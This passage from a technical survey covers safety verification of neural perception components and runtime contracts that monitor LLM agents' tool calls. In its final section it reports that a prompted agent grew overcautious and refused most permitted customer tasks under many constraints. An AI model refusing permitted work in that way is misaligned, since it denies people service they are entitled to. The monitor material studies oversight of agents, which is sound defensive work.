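A larger M is easier for the network to conform to but harder to prove safe. Any network conforms if M(x) contains every possible estimate, but the controller will mishandle some of those estimates. The proof is easiest when M(x) contains only the true value, but no real network conforms to that requirement.

In the lane example, the best choice is the largest correct M, because we can write it down and check whether the network's estimates fall inside it. Astorga and colleagues point out that for a real vehicle, this set may be too complex to express in any reasonable logic. Engineers then have to use a simpler set that lies inside the one the controller tolerates and still covers the network's outputs. The methods differ in whether they start from the set the controller tolerates or from the network's outputs.

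They all use data from the particular network. *Refining Perception Contracts* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2023) contrasts this with the weakest assumptions computed for TaxiNet, which ignore the actual perception component. If the developers retrain the network, a fitted contract remains correct but may no longer cover the new network's outputs.

### Starting from what the controller tolerates

In 2022, Hsieh, Li and colleagues, in *Verifying Controllers with Vision-based Perception Using Safe Approximate Abstractions*, built such sets for a simulated electric cart driving at 2.8 metres per second in a 4-metre lane. The cart's camera images go to LaneNet, a neural network that finds lane markings, and the rest of the perception software turns its output into a distance from the lane centre and a heading. The researchers took all states within 1.2 metres of the centre and 15 degrees of straight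 ahead, and divided them into 40, 80 or 160 cells. For each cell they did three things:

1. They fitted a linear formula for the network's average estimate as a function of the true values. This gives the centre of M(x), and because each cell has its own formula, M is *piecewise affine*.
2. They used an optimiser to find the estimate nearest to that centre that would take the cart out of the invariant set from some state in the cell. The radius of M(x) stops just short of it.
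3. They measured how many of at least 300 test images produced an estimate inside M(x).

The contract is correct by construction, and a program-analysis tool confirmed this on the controller's C code. The allowed radius is smaller for a biased network. In the lane example, if the network's average estimate were 10% too low, the set at the edge would be centred on 1.8 metres. The nearest dangerous estimates start just below 1.6 metres, so the radius would be 0.2 metres instead of 0.4.

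In several cells of the finest grid, over 90% of test estimates fell inside the contract. With 300 images, the true proportion is at most 6.2 percentage points below the measured one, at 90% confidence. Hsieh and colleagues warn against reading these proportions as the probability that the cart is safe, because they sampled the states uniformly and a real cart visits some states more often than others.

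The contract did worst in the middle of the lane, where a cart is safest, because the invariant required that the cart's tracking error (a combination of its offset and its heading error) never grow. In the lane example without any push, this requirement is |x − y/2| ≤ |x|, which allows an error of up to |x| in either direction. A car 10 centimetres from the centre may misjudge its position by only 10 centimetres, and a car exactly on the centre line may not misjudge it at all. When Hsieh and colleagues replaced this invariant with a fixed upper limit on the tracking error, the poor cells in the middle disappeared. The remaining poor cells were the truly dangerous ones, where the cart is near the edge and pointing outwards. A robot that drives between rows of corn and tobacco showed almost the same pattern when its invariant required that the error never grow.

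A ball is a crude approximation of a set that may extend much further in one direction than another. Astorga and colleagues therefore describe the contract with a logical formula, which they find using two programs. A learner starts with pairs of true values and network estimates that are known to be harmless, and builds a decision tree that accepts them all. An optimiser then searches for a pair that the tree accepts but that would break the invariant. If it finds one, the learner adds the pair as a counterexample and builds a new tree.

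The researchers also relaxed the invariant to let the tracking error grow as long as it stays below a threshold. In the lane example, a threshold of 0.5 metres raises the allowance from 0.1 to 0.9 metres at 10 centimetres from the centre.

The training data for the same type of cart consisted of 24,144 pairs in 40 regions. In 30 of these regions, every training estimate was harmless under the relaxed invariant. With the richer of two sets of features and speeds from 2.5 to 3 metres per second, the method found a contract in all 40. In the ten regions with harmful estimates, the contract accepts only the harmless ones, so the network is already known to violate it there. The existence of a contract for a region is therefore no evidence that the cart is safe in it.

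One of the published contracts applies when the cart is 0.6 to 1.2 metres left of the centre and pointing slightly back towards it. Part of it requires the heading error to be below 0.132 radians (about 7.6 degrees) whenever the distance error (in metres) and the heading error (in radians) add up to less than 0.163. These limits apply only to errors that steer the cart further from the centre, as was the case at the edge in the lane example.

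The formulas fit much better than the balls but take longer to compute. In a comparison at constant speed, the simpler kind of formula took an average of 94 seconds per region, compared with 5 seconds for the balls, and failed in two of the 40 regions. Where it succeeded, it accepted almost all the harmless training estimates, while the balls accepted 95% of them in the safe regions and 51% in the others. The proof of correctness has a small gap because the optimiser sometimes returned only false counterexamples, caused by rounding and approximated trigonometry. Astorga and colleagues treated the contract as safe in those cases, though they acknowledge that they had not strictly proved it.

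A contract can also catch mistakes that do no harm during a test. In one simulated run, the network mistook a three-lane road for a two-lane road, and the cart kept its heading when it should have steered right. This did not break the invariant at low speed, but it would have at higher speeds. The contract has to hold for every speed in the model, so the estimate violates it even at low speed. Checking the contract requires the true position, which is available in a simulator or on a specially equipped test track but not on an ordinary road.

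### Starting from what the network outputs

Li, Yang and colleagues work in the reverse order, first making M large enough to contain a chosen share of the network's estimates and then checking whether the system is safe with that M. If it isn't, their algorithm splits the set of starting positions into smaller parts and removes some environmental conditions. Under fewer conditions the estimates usually vary less, so a smaller M can contain the same share. The algorithm stops when it has either a contract it can prove correct or a set of starting positions and conditions that breaks the requirement.

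Their main case is a simulated aircraft that lands by camera. It starts 2.3 kilometres from the touchdown point and 120 metres up, and must stay inside a series of shrinking boxes. A network finds key points on the runway in each image, and a geometric calculation turns them into a position. The researchers varied the ambient light and the angle of the sun. They asked for a contract that covers at least 90% of estimates, with 99.9% confidence and a margin of one percentage point. The number of samples n follows from Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far a measured proportion can stray from the true one:

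n = ln(1/0.001) / (2 × 0.01²) ≈ 34,500

They used 40,000. After 12 rounds of refinement, the algorithm found a set of lighting conditions and a contract that covered 92.4% of the sampled estimates. It also proved that the aircraft stays in its boxes if every estimate obeys the contract.

Engineers can learn about the network from the conditions the algorithm removed. It removed most of the very dim and very bright conditions. It also removed some conditions with nearly normal light in which sun glare hid the key points, although the same sun angles were acceptable in dimmer light. All 30 simulated landings under the remaining conditions met the requirement, while eight of ten under the removed conditions violated it. For a different set of starting positions, the algorithm returned a counterexample, and all 30 simulated landings from that counterexample failed.

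The proof assumes that every estimate satisfies the contract, but only 98.6% did in the 30 successful landings. Those landings produced about 30,000 estimates, so an average landing included around 14 that the proof doesn't cover. The aircraft stayed safe, presumably because it changes course slowly and isolated errors have little effect. The evidence that real estimates keep the aircraft safe therefore comes from the 30 simulations, and 30 successes out of 30 are compatible with a failure rate of nearly one in ten.

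The gap between proof and measurement is wider in the other case study, a racing drone that flies through gates. Its perception is so sensitive to conditions that the researchers required only 70% conformance. They reached 72.4% after 23 refinements. All 20 simulated flights under the accepted conditions were safe, compared with only one of 20 under the other conditions. Li and colleagues add that the conformance figures hold only if the images encountered in operation come from the same distribution as the sampled ones.

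### Contracts for stability

A car can stay in R while weaving from one edge of the lane to the other forever. If it also has to settle near the centre, an invariant set isn't enough. Settling is a liveness property, and control engineers prove it with a *Lyapunov function* V, which assigns each state a number, roughly its distance from where the system ought to be. If V falls fast enough wherever the system is outside a target region, the system must converge on that region. An analyst can therefore check a condition at each state instead of reasoning directly about the distant future.

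*Lyapunov Perception Contracts for Operating Design Domains* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2025) replaces the old correctness condition with the requirement that V must fall for every estimate in M(x), and leaves conformance unchanged. In the lane example without any push, V = x² falls exactly when y lies strictly between 0 and 4x (for positive x), so the error must be smaller than |x|. The allowed error now shrinks towards the centre of the lane instead of the edge. The requirement remains achievable because V does not have to fall inside the target region. If that region extends 0.3 metres either side of the centre line, a network that is never wrong by more than 0.3 metres meets the condition everywhere else.

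Their algorithm learns M from data as before, then divides the states into a fine grid and uses CROWN, a tool that computes guaranteed bounds on functions, to check that V falls in every cell outside the target region. If the check fails, the algorithm narrows the range of environmental conditions and tries again. The result is a contract and an *operating design domain*, the range of conditions in which the system's makers can vouch for it. The researchers applied the algorithm to a landing system whose target was a position error below 3.6 metres, once with rendered images and once with Google Earth images of Heathrow and O'Hare airports under varying light and snow. In both cases it found a contract and a domain in which it could show that the landing system is stable. The domains had irregular shapes, so a simple upper limit on snow or lower limit on light would not have described them.

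As with the earlier contracts, that result depends on conformance, which the algorithm estimates from samples. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* likewise notes that perception contracts assume a bound on the estimator's accuracy, chosen so that the rest of the proof holds.

### Correcting estimates during operation

M(x) is no use to a car on the road, because the car doesn't know x. It does know its estimate y, and can ask which true states might have produced it. The set of these states is the *preimage* of the contract:

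M⁻¹(y) = all x such that y is in M(x)

If the network conforms to M, the true state is always in this set. In *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications*, Sun, Yang and Mitra (2024) had already used data to learn sets of this kind, which contain the true value with high probability. In *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, Miao, Darir and Mitra use the preimage to correct the estimate. Their system picks the riskiest state in the set and gives the controller the observation that corresponds to that state.

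Suppose the network in the lane example can be wrong by up to 1 metre. This error is too large for the original controller. If the car is at the edge, 2 metres from the centre, and the network reports 1 metre, the controller moves the car back by only 0.5 metres. A push of 0.8 metres can then leave it at 2 − 0.5 + 0.8 = 2.3 metres. With the correction, the controller takes a reading of 1 metre to mean that the car is somewhere between 0 and 2 metres. It acts as if the car were at 2 metres and moves it back by 1 metre. A car that started at either end of that range is then at most 1.8 metres from the centre after the worst push.

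The safety theorem for this method requires conformance and a measure of risk under which any command that is safe in a riskier state is also safe in every less risky one. Following distance has this property, since braking that is hard enough for a gap of 10 metres is hard enough for 20, but distance from the lane centre does not. In the example, a reading of 0 means that the car is anywhere from −1 to 1, and both ends are equally risky by this measure. If the controller acts as if the car were at 1 when it is really at −1, the next position can be −1 − 0.5 − 0.8 = −2.3, which is outside the lane. Miao and colleagues combined distance to the lane boundary, distance to the car ahead and heading into one measure, and chose the weights by trial to try to satisfy the condition.

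They tested the method in a driving simulator on a car that keeps its lane and follows another vehicle. Three roads, six kinds of weather and three controllers gave 54 scenarios. With the true state as input, the car completed all 54 safely. With the networks' estimates, it completed only the nine in clear weather. In the other 45, with rain or fog, it hit the car ahead or left its lane. The correction made 33 of these 45 (73%) safe, and the nine clear-weather scenarios remained safe. The corrected runs took 2.8% longer on average than runs with perfect perception, so the car was not simply braking all the time. *Safe Autonomy*, Miao's 2024 master's thesis, reported the 73% before the 2026 paper did.

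The other 12 scenarios failed because the computed set did not always contain the true state. The researchers learned the preimage from about 5,000 pairs of estimates and true states, rather than deriving it from a contract they had proved correct, which would have been difficult. They used a Bayesian neural network, which gives a spread of answers instead of a single one. On new scenarios, its set contained the true state 91.2% of the time. When the set omits the true state, the riskiest state in the set can be safer than the real one, and the controller then reacts too weakly.

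At that rate, about one estimate in eleven falls outside the theorem, so some of the 33 successful runs probably included such estimates too. Whether such an estimate causes an accident seems to depend on the controller. Nine of the 12 failures happened with one of the three steering methods, three with another and none with the third, although all three used the same perception networks and the same correction. Miao and colleagues expect any set learned from data to have this weakness. It should be worst for images unlike the training data. *ATOM-CBF* (Yun and Azizan, 2026) addresses that case with a controller that estimates how unfamiliar its current input is and adapts to the added uncertainty.

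## How does a tolerated rate of accidents become a required error rate?

Local specifications and perception contracts allow no exceptions, but every network in the studies above sometimes breaks them. Engineers have long had the same problem with valves and circuit boards. They decide how often a system may fail, given how much harm the failure would do, and divide that rate among the parts. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) does this for an aircraft warning system. The calculation starts with the severity of a failure and ends with the share of images in which a neural network may overlook a sign.

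### From severity to a share of the risk

The system warns pilots when a taxiing aircraft nears an area it must not enter, such as a one-way taxiway or a road. A camera films the view ahead, and a network checks each image for a "No Entry" sign. Conventional code then uses a series of these results to determine whether a sign is really there, and a controller sends the alert to the cockpit.

Aviation authorities set a *quantitative safety objective* for each kind of failure, an upper limit on its average probability. The limit is lower for failures with worse consequences. Pilots look out for the signs themselves, so a missing alert matters only when they are distracted. Pai therefore treats it as a minor failure, which US guidance allows at a rate of 10⁻³ per flight hour. An aircraft that relied on the network alone would face a lower limit, even with the same signs and camera.

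The next step is a *fault tree*, a diagram that starts from the failure and works down through the events that could cause it. The warning system is a single chain with no backup, so any fault in the hardware, the controller or the sign detection is enough to lose the alert. The probabilities of these causes roughly add up, so each can have only part of the total. Over an average four-hour flight, the whole objective comes to 4 × 10⁻³. Pai assigns a tenth of this, 4 × 10⁻⁴, to missed signs, keeping the figure that Dmitriev and colleagues had chosen in a 2024 study of a very similar system. The aircraft passes two signs on an average flight, which leaves 2 × 10⁻⁴ for each. Pai states this figure per taxi operation, which is equivalent if the aircraft meets one sign each time it taxis.

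Putting a network into a fault tree breaks with convention. Aviation engineers calculate failure rates for hardware only. For software they prescribe how carefully it must be developed, with more rigour where an error would do more harm. A finished network is software too, and it gives the same answer whenever it receives the same image. Pai justifies treating its errors as random because the images vary. If Pr(x) is the probability that image x turns up in operation, then

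Pr(failure) = Σ Pr(x), summed over every image x that the network gets wrong

This failure probability depends on both the network and its surroundings. It can change if an airport replaces its signs or the aircraft starts flying to snowier places, even if the network stays the same.

### Twelve images and a threshold

The network does not have to find the sign in every image, because the system has time to examine several. The aircraft taxis at up to 15.4 metres per second, and the system has to detect signs from at most 85 metres away. If the pilot takes three seconds to react, the aircraft covers 46 metres in that time and another 20 while braking at 6 m/s². That leaves about 19 metres, or 1.2 seconds, for detection. Dmitriev and colleagues calculated from figures like these that the system should base its decision on 12 images.

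In Pai's version, the code confirms a sign if the network finds it in at least six of the 12 images. The alert therefore fails if the network misses the sign seven times or more. Let p be the probability of a miss in one image, and assume for now that misses are independent. The number of misses then follows the binomial distribution:

Pr(no alert) = Σ C(12, i) × pⁱ × (1 − p)¹²⁻ⁱ, for i from 7 to 12

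Here C(12, i) is the number of ways to choose which i images are the misses. With p = 0.1 the terms are:

- 7 misses: 792 × 0.1⁷ × 0.9⁵ ≈ 4.68 × 10⁻⁵
- 8 misses: 495 × 0.1⁸ × 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.32 × 10⁻⁵
- 9 or more misses: about 0.02 × 10⁻⁵

The sum is 5.0 × 10⁻⁵, a quarter of the allowance. It reaches the full 2 × 10⁻⁴ when p is about 0.124. Pai makes 0.124 the limit on the network's true miss rate and 0.1 the limit on the rate measured in tests, because a network can do worse in operation than in testing. If the system had only one look at the sign, the network could miss it only 0.02% of the time. Under the independence assumption, taking 12 looks allows a miss rate about 600 times higher.

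The threshold belongs to the conventional code, so changing it changes the requirement on the network, just as adding postage did in the refund example. The same formula gives the figures for other thresholds, and for false alerts when there is no sign:

| Detections needed (of 12) | Permitted miss probability per image | Chance of a false alert per window, if the network wrongly sees a sign in 10% of images |
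|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.17 | 0.43% |
| 6 | 0.12 | 0.05% |
| 7 | 0.08 | 0.005% |

Pai considers only situations in which a sign is present, and concedes that the requirements are too optimistic until they account for false detections. Dmitriev and colleagues had used a different distribution and combined a threshold of five with a permitted miss probability of 0.19. By the binomial formula, that combination would miss a fraction of 4.0 × 10⁻⁴ of signs, twice the allowed fraction.

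One of Pai's requirements, a limit of 0.187 on the proportion of misses among the 12 images, does not follow from the safety objective. The limit is the mean plus one standard deviation for a network with p = 0.1. Such a network exceeds it whenever it misses three or more images, which happens in 11% of windows. In nearly all of those windows the code still confirms the sign, so the misses cause no harm.

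### When misses come in runs

Successive images of a sign look much alike, so a network that misses the sign in one image is likely to miss it in the next. In the extreme case, all 12 images in a window have the same outcome, so the alert fails with probability p, just as it would with a single image. The permitted miss probability then falls from 0.124 to 0.0002.

Much weaker correlation is enough to exceed the allowance. Suppose the network misses the sign in 9.6% of images in ordinary windows, but low sun raises the rate to 50% in one window out of a hundred. The average is still 10%, so the network meets the requirement for single images. But at a miss rate of 50%, the chance of seven or more misses in a window is 39%. The low-sun windows alone therefore contribute 0.01 × 0.39 = 3.9 × 10⁻³, about 19 times the whole allowance. If glare hid the sign completely for a whole window, one such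 window in about 6,700 would use up the part of the allowance left over by independent misses.

The error rate that the binomial formula permits is also surprisingly insensitive to the safety objective. If the objective were a thousand times stricter, at 2 × 10⁻⁷, the formula would still permit the network to miss the sign in 4.4% of images, about a third of the original figure. The whole calculation depends on the misses being independent, because independent misses rarely occur together in large numbers.

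Pai acknowledges that neither the images nor the network's answers are independent, but says that independence is assumed only to set the requirements, which developers must verify with realistic sequences of images. This defence works for the requirement that the system miss fewer than 2 × 10⁻⁴ of signs, since a developer who measures that rate on real approaches needs no assumption about single images. Pai also argues that any network verified against the requirements will meet the safety objective. This is true if the verification covers the rate per sign, but the low-sun example shows that verifying the rate per image alone is not enough. The required rate per image is a reasonable target for the people training the network, but meeting it is weak evidence that the system will give the alert.

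Whether errors are independent depends on what causes them. *The missing link* (Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2021) considers a car that repeatedly misjudges the position of an oncoming car. It treats the errors as independent from one image to the next if rain causes them, but not if the other car's reflective surface does, because the surface stays the same throughout the encounter. It therefore allows a different formula for each condition.

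### Dividing the system's contract by the controller's

Pai's surrounding code only counts detections. A controller that responds to them in more complicated ways needs a more general calculation, and the quotient of contracts provides one. If the system's contract is C = (A, G) and the existing part's is C′ = (A′, G′), *Pacti* gives the quotient C/C′, the least restrictive contract for the missing part, as

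- assumption: A ∩ (¬A′ ∪ G′)
- guarantee: (A′ ∩ G) ∪ ¬A ∪ (A′ ∩ ¬G′)

where ∩ means "and", ∪ means "or" and ¬ means "not". The designer of the missing part may assume that the system's environment behaves as agreed, and that the existing part keeps its promise whenever its own assumption holds. In return, the missing part has to make the existing part's assumption true and bring about the system's guarantee. It owes nothing if the environment violates A, or if the existing part breaks its promise although its assumption held.

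A small example from the paper has two stages in a row. The first stage exists and turns an input i into a value o. The second is missing and has to turn o into the final output o′.

- The system's contract: if i ≤ 1, then o′ ≤ 2i + 1.
- The first stage's contract: if i ≤ 2, then o ≤ 2i.

1. Every i up to 1 is also below 2, so the first stage's assumption holds and the designer can rely on o ≤ 2i.
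2. Since i is at most 1, the second stage will never receive an o above 2.
3. The output must stay below 2i + 1, but the second stage does not receive i. The designer knows only that 2i is at least o, so the limit could be as low as o + 1.
4. The quotient is therefore: if o ≤ 2, then o′ ≤ o + 1.

The third step makes the requirement stricter because the interface leaves out i, as happened with the monitor that received only the taxiing aircraft's estimates. Pacti, the software the paper describes, works with linear inequalities and keeps only the missing part's own inputs and outputs. To get a contract into this form, it may return one stricter than the true quotient. The stricter contract is safe but may exclude some acceptable components.

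The paper applies the method to a car that approaches a crosswalk and uses one of three controllers, depending on whether it detects a pedestrian, another object or nothing. Let d be the distance, from 1 to 10, and let TP be the *true positive rate*, the proportion of pedestrians that the detector recognises as pedestrians. The system's contract is that the car behaves correctly towards a pedestrian with a probability of at least 0.99 × (1 − 0.1d). According to the controller's contract, this probability is at least 1.58 × TP − 0.622, provided that TP is 0.6 or more. The quotient is simple enough to work out by hand:

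1.58 × TP − 0.622 ≥ 0.99 − 0.099d

TP ≥ 1.02 − 0.063d

At distance 1 the detector must recognise 96% of pedestrians, and at distance 5 it must recognise 71%. Beyond about 6.7 the minimum stays at 60%, because the controller's contract does not cover lower rates. The researchers computed the controller's behaviour only for a sampled range of rates, so 60% is the lowest rate in their data and may not be the point where the car becomes unsafe. For other objects and for an empty crosswalk, the system's contract requires less than the lowest rates in the controller's contract, so the goal for the whole system constrains only the rate for pedestrians.

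The calculation can also show that a goal is impossible. If the engineers wanted 99% at every distance, the detector would have to recognise 102% of pedestrians. Even with perfect detection, the controller's contract guarantees only 1.58 − 0.622 = 95.8%, so the engineers would have to improve the controller or find a tighter bound on its behaviour.

The objection to Pai's figures also applies to these. The controller's contract comes from a probabilistic model in which the detector's average error rates determine what happens at each step. If a pedestrian's clothing makes the detector fail at every step, the danger is greater than those averages imply.

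### From hazards to metrics in a safety case

Developers present such calculations to regulators as part of a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough. Salay and colleagues found that safety cases for automated driving lacked an argument linking the performance of components to the safety of the vehicle. In one published template, the top claim is that the vehicles average at most 89 crashes per million miles, and a claim at the bottom is that a detector correctly identifies traffic lights in 87% of the images that contain them. The template includes no explanation of how the second figure affects the first.

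The University of York's AMLAS method (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) structures the argument around the component's development, from the safety requirements that engineers allocate to it through data, training and verification to deployment. Researchers from York had also helped derive requirements for a pedestrian detector. They started from the rule that the car must stop if a pedestrian is crossing and arrived at a requirement to locate pedestrians to within 50 centimetres. Salay and colleagues call this example compelling but note that it offers no general way to derive the second requirement from the first.

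Their own template, ISCaP (Integration Safety Case for Perception), starts from a limit on the probability that a perception error causes a crash. They treat this limit as a risk budget and divide it among *hazardous misperception patterns*. Each pattern pairs a driving situation with the sequences of errors that could cause a crash in it, and its share of the risk is a product:

P(situation) × P(errors, given the situation) × P(crash, given both)

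The network mainly affects the second factor. Engineers split that factor by conditions that make perception harder without changing how the car drives, such as weather or lighting. The lowest level of the argument is the rate of one specific error, measured on images from that situation and those conditions. A separate allowance covers crashes that fit none of the patterns. For example, one catalogue of crash types covers 99.4% of reported crashes involving light vehicles, so the remaining 0.6% could be a basis for that allowance.

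Salay and colleagues worked through one pattern, a stopped car ahead, for a network that detects objects with a laser scanner. At 40 km/h, in the worst case, a lapse in braking of 0.48 seconds is enough to cause a collision. That is five frames at ten frames per second. The tracking software forgets a car only after nine consecutive misses, so it takes at least 14 misses to cause a dangerous lapse. The approach lasts at most 55 frames, and the binomial formula gives the probability of 14 or more misses among them:

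| | Ordinary scenes | Crowded scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Test frames | 1,479 | 67 |
| Measured miss rate | 5.2% | 4.5% |
| Miss rate with a margin for sampling error | 6.7% | 11.0% |
| Probability of 14 or more misses | 1.15 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.06 × 10⁻³ |

Crowded scenes make up at most 4.3% of the total but account for 89% of the combined risk figure of 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ per approach. The network did slightly better in crowds than elsewhere, but the risk in crowds looks high because there were only 67 crowded test frames. Collecting more of these frames would be the quickest way to strengthen the argument.

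The researchers assumed that the car meets this situation at every intersection, or once every 500 metres, so their bound permits about one crash every 5,000 kilometres. That is a long way from showing that the detector is safe enough. The bound is pessimistic because it counts any 14 misses as a crash, even when they are scattered harmlessly over the approach. But it is too optimistic about repeated misses. Salay and colleagues expect that a network that misses an unusual-looking car once will probably keep missing it. If that happened with one stopped car in 10,000, the crash rate would double to about one every 2,500 kilometres.

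### Why average accuracy is the wrong metric

The miss rates in the stopped-car example cover only the car directly ahead. Standard metrics such as *recall*, the proportion of all objects that the detector finds, weight every miss equally. Suppose a test set contains 10,000 cars, 500 of them directly ahead. Detector A misses 3% of cars wherever they are, or 300 in total. Detector B misses 20% of the cars directly ahead and 1% of the others, or 195 in total. B's recall is 98%, higher than A's 97%. But using the miss rates for cars directly ahead, the stopped-car formula gives fewer than one dangerous sequence in a billion approaches for A and one in five for B.

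An average weights each error by how often its circumstances occur in the test set, which has little to do with the harm the error causes. Averages are suitable when all the errors they cover have similar consequences. Pai can use plain recall because a missed "No Entry" sign counts the same wherever the sign stands, but recall doesn't show whether the misses are consecutive.

Some errors cause more serious crashes than others, but the basic form of ISCaP has only one level of severity. Salay and colleagues suggest running a parallel argument for each level, with its own limit, so that a low rate of minor collisions cannot compensate for a high rate of fatal ones.

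### What the guidance demands and leaves open

For road vehicles, the main document is ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024). Developers who follow it derive safety requirements for an AI component from those of the vehicle and support them with an assurance argument. Because it covers every kind of vehicle function, each manufacturer has to get the numbers from its own hazard analysis.

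A 2024 concept paper from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) gives detailed guidance for aviation. Where a safety assessment needs numbers, developers must choose metrics that give a conservative estimate of how often each type of failure occurs. They should add a margin for the difference between performance in training and in operation. They should also analyse how the code that runs after the network changes the failure probabilities, as Pai does with the threshold, and look for operating conditions in which errors are unusually frequent. The agency points out that the error bounds of learning theory are only averages, which developers have to take into account.

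The concept paper suggests a sequence of steps for this but no method for calculating a metric's required value from a safety objective. It acknowledges in a footnote that relating probabilities in machine learning to safety analysis is difficult and needs more research. Pai wrote the braking example to help fill this gap. For now, EASA will not accept learned components at the two highest assurance levels for aircraft equipment, which apply where a failure would do the most harm. This limits derived error rates to functions whose failure would do less harm.

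EASA is now turning its guidance into rules. It proposed a first set of specifications in November 2025, and *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (Bailey, 2025) reported that a second proposal, applying them to particular areas of aviation, would follow in 2026. EASA (2026) has also proposed a third issue of the concept paper, which adds reinforcement learning and operations with no human present. In a paper for a conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) cautioned that it may be difficult to describe a learned system's behaviour fully by passing requirements down from the system to its parts. Pai's method does not need a full description, since it sets limits only on the errors that contribute to a hazard.

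The industry's own standard is still a draft. SAE International and the European standards body EUROCAE are developing it jointly, as ARP6983 and ED-324 respectively. In August 2025 they planned to publish it in June 2026 (SAE International and EUROCAE, 2025), but EUROCAE's *WG-114*, the working group in charge, now gives a target of 31 December 2026. Parts of Pai's method have already informed the committees' work. Their companion document on use cases is not due until June 2027.

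## What can tool-calling code require of a language model?

A language model working as an agent acts through *tool calls*. It writes a function's name and arguments, and the scaffold runs the function and returns the reply. The interface is now a sequence of calls and replies, and whether a call is acceptable depends on the earlier ones. The backward calculation from the refund example still works, but it has to cover a whole run.

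### A refund over several calls

Suppose the shop's agent has two tools. One asks the shop's policy service to approve a refund, and the other pays an amount. The scaffold runs this code for them:

```
check_policy():    ok := ok or reply
refund(amount):    pay(amount);  r := r + amount
```

Here reply is the policy service's answer (true for yes), and ok starts as false. As before, p is the price and r is the total refunded so far. The shop keeps its rule that r may never exceed p, and adds that no money may leave before an approval. Both rules fit into one safety property, S:

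r ≤ p and (r = 0 or ok)

Assume that the tool accepts only positive amounts. The condition for a payment is then the earlier bound plus an approval:

wp(refund(amount), S) = (amount ≤ p − r) and ok

The condition for check_policy is r ≤ p and (r = 0 or ok or reply). This is true whenever S is true, so the model may request approval at any time.

Now take a run of three calls: check_policy(), refund(a), refund(b). The calculation starts from the last call.

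1. Before refund(b): ok and b ≤ p − r.
2. Before refund(a): ok and a + b ≤ p − r.
3. Before check_policy(): (ok or reply) and a + b ≤ p − r.

At the start, ok is false and r is zero, so the run is safe exactly when the policy service returns yes and a + b ≤ p.

The model chooses a and b, but it doesn't choose the reply. If it commits to all three calls in advance, it can't meet the requirement, because the service may refuse. If it reads the reply before it pays, it can. The requirement must therefore mention replies as well as calls. (A scaffold that checked ok and the amount itself before paying would leave nothing to require of the model.)

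### The requirement as a formula and as an automaton

Engineers usually write conditions on traces in *temporal logic*, which adds operators for time to ordinary logic. An agent's session ends, so the suitable version is linear temporal logic on finite traces, or LTLf. Its main operators are G (always), F (eventually), X (at the next step) and U (until). The shop's requirement has two parts:

- (¬refund U approved) ∨ G ¬refund
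- G (total ≤ p)

Under the first formula, the model can make refund calls only after an approval has arrived. In the second, total is the sum of all refunds so far plus the one the model is proposing.

A small automaton can check both. It has three states, and any event missing from the table leaves the state unchanged.

| State | Approval arrives | Refund call, total ≤ p | Refund call, total > p |
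|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting | go to Approved | go to Error | go to Error |
| Approved | stay | stay | go to Error |

For a $100 purchase, an approval followed by refunds of $60 and $40 leaves the automaton in the Approved state, and a further refund of $5 moves it to Error. A monitor that runs the automaton before each tool call executes can block the $5 refund.

The automaton is this small because a separate counter tracks the total. Without the counter, the automaton would need a state for each possible amount already refunded. It would then have 103 states if refunds are in whole dollars and 10,003 if they are in cents.

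### Contracts for tool calls

Xiao and colleagues built ContrAgent, a system based on formulas and automata of this kind. Its basic unit is the *interaction predicate*, which tests a tool call and the session's state and always gives the same answer for the same input. Structural predicates test conditions such as whether the agent calls a certain tool, an argument matches a pattern, or the caller holds a permission. Numeric predicates compare a quantity with a fixed bound, as in "at most two transfers". The counters stay outside the automaton, as in the shop example. The published catalogue includes counts of calls and tokens but no ready-made running total of an argument such as the refund amount.

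One refund rule in the paper is stricter than the derived requirement, and another is weaker. The first forbids refunds before an approval but also requires an approval to occur, so a session in which the customer only asks about opening hours would violate it. The second forbids refunds only until the agent has called the policy check, so the agent may pay even after the policy service has refused. Both rules look reasonable until someone compares them with what the shop wants to prevent.

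ContrAgent also separates the agent's mistakes from other people's. Each predicate belongs either to the agent (its calls, their arguments and their number) or to the environment (tool results, user input, permissions). A contract's assumption may use only environment predicates. At each step the contract has one of three values:

- *IDLE*, if the environment has broken the assumption for good.
- *FAIL*, if the agent has broken the guarantee for good while the assumption could still hold.
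- *ACTIVE*, in all other cases.

Suppose a contract assumes that the policy service returns valid authorisations. If the service sends a corrupt reply, the contract becomes IDLE and the report attributes the failure to the environment. The monitor stops the event wherever the fault lies, but a tool that produced a bad result may already have acted by then.

This separation depends on how the scaffold handles failed lookups. In *Agentic Behavior Engineering*, a method for writing behaviour contracts in companies, Song (2026) insists that software must never turn a failed lookup into a default value such as zero or false. In the shop, recording a failed approval lookup as false would only delay a refund. But if the service that reports earlier refunds times out and the scaffold records r as zero, the bound p − r rises to the full price, and the model can overpay while staying within it.

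If the guarantee is a liveness property, such as "a confirmation follows every refund", the contract stays ACTIVE until the session ends, when the monitor sends the agent a reminder of anything outstanding. Xiao and colleagues note that ContrAgent may also report a safety violation only after it has become unavoidable, because it saves time by simplifying each formula step by step instead of building its full automaton.

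### How well the contracts work

Xiao and colleagues ran live agents only on SOPBench, a benchmark of customer-service tasks in seven fields such as banking and hotels. Each task comes with an operating procedure that either permits or forbids what the customer wants. They used Gemini 2.5 Flash as the agent and ran 40 tasks per field.

| Condition | Permitted tasks completed | Forbidden tasks blocked | Extra time per task |
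|---|---|---|---|
| No procedure | 91% | 32% | none |
| Procedure in the prompt | 64% | 94% | 0.905 s |
| Second language model judges each call | 24% | 98% | 1.34 s |
| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% | 0.135 s |

The prompted agent became too cautious as the procedures grew. It completed 87% of permitted tasks with one or two constraints, but only 18% with ten or more. A monitor's verdict doesn't depend on how well the model follows instructions. On a weaker model, ContrAgent still blocked 98% of forbidden tasks, while the share blocked by prompting fell from 94% to 45%.

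The same contracts did less well on recorded runs, where they caught 75.1% of 5,435 unsafe traces. Perfect information about the most influential predicate would have raised this only to 75.4%. Xiao and colleagues conclude that the missed traces are violations their rules don't cover. Stronger models produced fewer unsafe traces. The sample of recorded runs contained 14 from GPT-5 and 417 from the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

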